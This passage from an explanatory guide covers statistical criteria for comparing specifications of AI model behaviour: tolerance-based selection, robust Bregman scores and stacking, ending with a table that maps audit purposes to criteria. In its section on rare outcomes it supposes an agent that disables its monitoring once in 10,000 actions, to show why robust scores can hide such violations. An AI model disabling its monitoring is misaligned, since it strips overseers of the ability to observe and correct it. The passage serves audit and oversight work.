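| 5% | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
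| 40% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a tolerance of 10%, the auditor would choose B. The auditor would also choose B using BIC, but its 144-nat margin over C hides that C is probably slightly closer to the truth.

The corrected loss estimates how well each specification would do with its best possible parameters. With fitted parameters, the expected loss on new prompts is higher by roughly another $d_k/(2n)$, which makes it 0.514 for B and 0.530 for C. An auditor who wants to predict the next responses should therefore use B, even if the tolerance is zero.

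When several candidates are equally simple, Choi and colleagues don't pick a single winner but score each candidate, so that those nearly tied can all score high. For the claims of 0.4 and 0.6 and the log with 520 refusals, the scores are about 0.71 and 0.99. The scores need not add up to one, and here they correctly show that the data barely distinguish the claims.

In a study of 8,454 brook trout, a common rule of thumb strongly indicated two ancestral populations. The new method showed that two populations described the fish hardly better than one, while four captured 65% of the possible improvement. In a simulation with seven candidates, the method identified the simplest candidate within the tolerance more reliably than the ordinary posterior, AIC and BIC, but this is a criterion the other methods do not use. At the smallest tolerance, where the simplest such candidate was the true model,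 they were competitive.

The method takes little computation because each candidate needs only one fit. But it requires independent observations and accurate parameter estimates, and it becomes difficult with many candidates. It also cannot determine the tolerance, so the auditor should show the results for several tolerances.

### Scores that limit the influence of rare outcomes

The log score has no lower limit, so one response that a specification considered nearly impossible can decide a comparison. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, replace it with a family of scores that includes

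$$S_\beta(p, y) = \frac{p(y)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1} - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{y'} p(y')^{\beta}$$

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. As $\beta$ approaches 1, comparisons approach those of the log score. For yes-or-no outcomes, $\beta = 2$ gives one half minus the Brier score. Held-out squared error and the log score are therefore two members of one family, and the auditor can try the values in between.

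The procedure uses the same score, $S_\beta$, to fit specifications and to compare them. It fits a specification by multiplying the prior by $\exp\big(\sum_i S_\beta\big)$ instead of by the likelihood, and compares specifications by predicting each observation from the others and averaging $S_\beta$. Choi, Spencer and Dey show that fitting with one score and comparing with another can select a candidate that is not the closest under either score.

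They report two cases with real or realistic data in which the winner changed:

- For 85 measurements of bacterial growth, the log score favoured a sharply bent curve over a smooth one by 16.1 nats, with a standard error of 7.7. Three measurements supplied 21% of the total absolute difference. At every $\beta$ above 1 that they tried, the smooth curve won.
- For 625 marks of wear on shoe soles, some models assumed that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground. One mark broke this rule, and under the log score it was enough to make those models lose. With $\beta$ above 1 they won, because they predicted nearly all the other marks better.

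Whether the second result is an improvement depends on the question. Ignoring the odd mark gives a better description of where wear usually occurs. But if the question is whether marks ever appear elsewhere, the odd mark already shows that they do, and the log score reflected this.

In safety work, the rare outcome is often the reason for the audit. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and disables its monitoring once. One specification gives disabling a probability of one in a billion per action, and another gives it one in a thousand. The log score favours the second by 3.8 nats. Squared error favours the first, and so does $S_\beta$ with $\beta$ as low as 1.1, because the second specification's overestimate is penalised slightly on each of the other 9,999 actions. An auditor who relied on squared error or on $S_\beta$ with such a $\beta$ would choose a specification under which the observed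 violation should almost never happen.

The auditor should look at the observations that contribute most to the difference before reducing their weight. If an observation is mislabelled, the auditor should correct the label or give every candidate the same allowance for labelling errors. If the behaviour is real and matters, the auditor should keep the log score. A higher $\beta$ is appropriate when the odd observations are real but irrelevant to the purpose, such as a few truncated outputs in a study of average ratings.

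Choi, Spencer and Dey advise reporting a range of $\beta$ values that includes 1, instead of looking for the best one. The sum over outcomes is easy to calculate for refusals and multiple-choice actions, but nobody can calculate it exactly for all possible texts. Standard errors for these scores are also less well understood than those for the log score.

### Weighting the candidates by held-out performance

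If the auditor only needs predictions, there may be no reason to choose a single specification. Stacking combines them. For each observation $i$ and candidate $k$, one calculates the probability $p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$ that the candidate gives to $y_i$ after learning from all the other observations. The weights are those that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k} w_k = 1$$

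When the two claims are refusal rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and the log has 520 refusals, the claims get weights of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The combined prediction is a refusal rate of 0.52, which matches the log even though both claims are wrong.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, compared stacking with weights based on the evidence. They drew data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and offered eight candidates with means from 1 to 8. The evidence-based weights concentrated on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking combined candidates and predicted better in all but very small samples. They then added copies of the candidate with mean 4. Each copy increased that prediction's total evidence-based weight and made the average worse, but did not affect stacking. This matters when a language model proposes the specifications, since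 many of its proposals may be near-duplicates.

Stacking does not always improve predictions. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) tested it in a system that samples candidate models from a written prompt. Weighting by model evidence put most of the weight on one candidate and stacking spread it over several, but the two methods predicted equally well. The paper interprets the spread as remaining uncertainty about which candidate is closest to the truth. That reading is risky because stacking weights are not probabilities that the candidates are true, and they can stay divided however much data the auditor collects. If the true refusal rate is 0.5, for example, the claims of 0.4 and 0.6 get half the weight each.

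In *Bridging Models and Modalities*, the combination predicted street data worse than the street model alone, but it predicted laboratory data much better, mainly by avoiding a few severe failures. A single set of weights is a compromise between the two kinds of data. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) instead lets the weights vary with each star's properties. An auditor could let them vary with a prompt's topic or length, but would then have more parameters to estimate.

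Refitting every candidate once for each left-out observation would take a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues instead reweight draws from the full posterior, and refit only when a diagnostic shows that this approximation has failed. They found leave-one-out estimates unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter, so a reward with 2,048 weights would need about 10,000 comparisons. Even with enough data, stacking can only combine the candidates' predictions. If the true refusal rate were 0.7 and the highest prediction were 0.6, stacking would put all its weight on the candidate that predicts 0.6.

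### From the purpose to a criterion

The purpose and the auditor's trust in the candidates largely determine the criterion:

| Purpose | Situation | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the mechanism | One candidate may be exactly right, and the priors have a known source | Marginal likelihood |
| Identify the mechanism | Every candidate is approximate | Simplest candidate within a tolerance, or the bagged posterior if the priors are part of the hypotheses |
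| Predict averages | The spread does not matter | Held-out squared error |
| Estimate rare or extreme behaviour | The auditor has checked the labels of the rare cases | Held-out log score |
| Predict without a single explanation | The candidates are good at different things | Stacking |
| Train a policy | The reward beats a baseline on the policy's own responses | Behaviour of a policy trained on it |

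With fewer than about five observations per parameter, the auditor should simplify the candidates or give them informative priors before comparing them. With more data, the auditor can use the standard error of the difference between two candidates' scores to check whether the log is long enough to separate them. In the example with three specifications, C leads B by 0.010 nats, and the auditor would need about 2,400 prompts for that lead to reach 1.96 standard errors. Until then, the auditor can say that B and C both beat A, but not which of the two is closer to the truth.

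When two criteria disagree, which two they are usually indicates the cause. If the evidence and the held-out log score favour different candidates, the likely cause is the prior or the early predictions, which the conditional marginal likelihood leaves out. If the held-out log score and squared error disagree, the auditor should check the assumed noise and rare outcomes. If the bagged posterior is near one half while the ordinary one is near 0 or 1, the logged data do not settle which candidate is better. If the posterior blends many poor parameter settings, a lower learning rate may help.

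The auditor should then report each criterion's result per prompt with its standard error, the baseline's score, the priors and how the result changes with their width, and the observations that contribute most to the difference. For the three specifications, the auditor would report that C is probably slightly closer to the truth, that B should predict responses to new prompts better at this sample size, and that B achieves 95% of C's improvement with 8 parameters instead of 60. If B and C would lead to the same decision about the system, the auditor does not have to choose between them. Otherwise, the most useful new data are responses to the prompts on which their predictions differ most.
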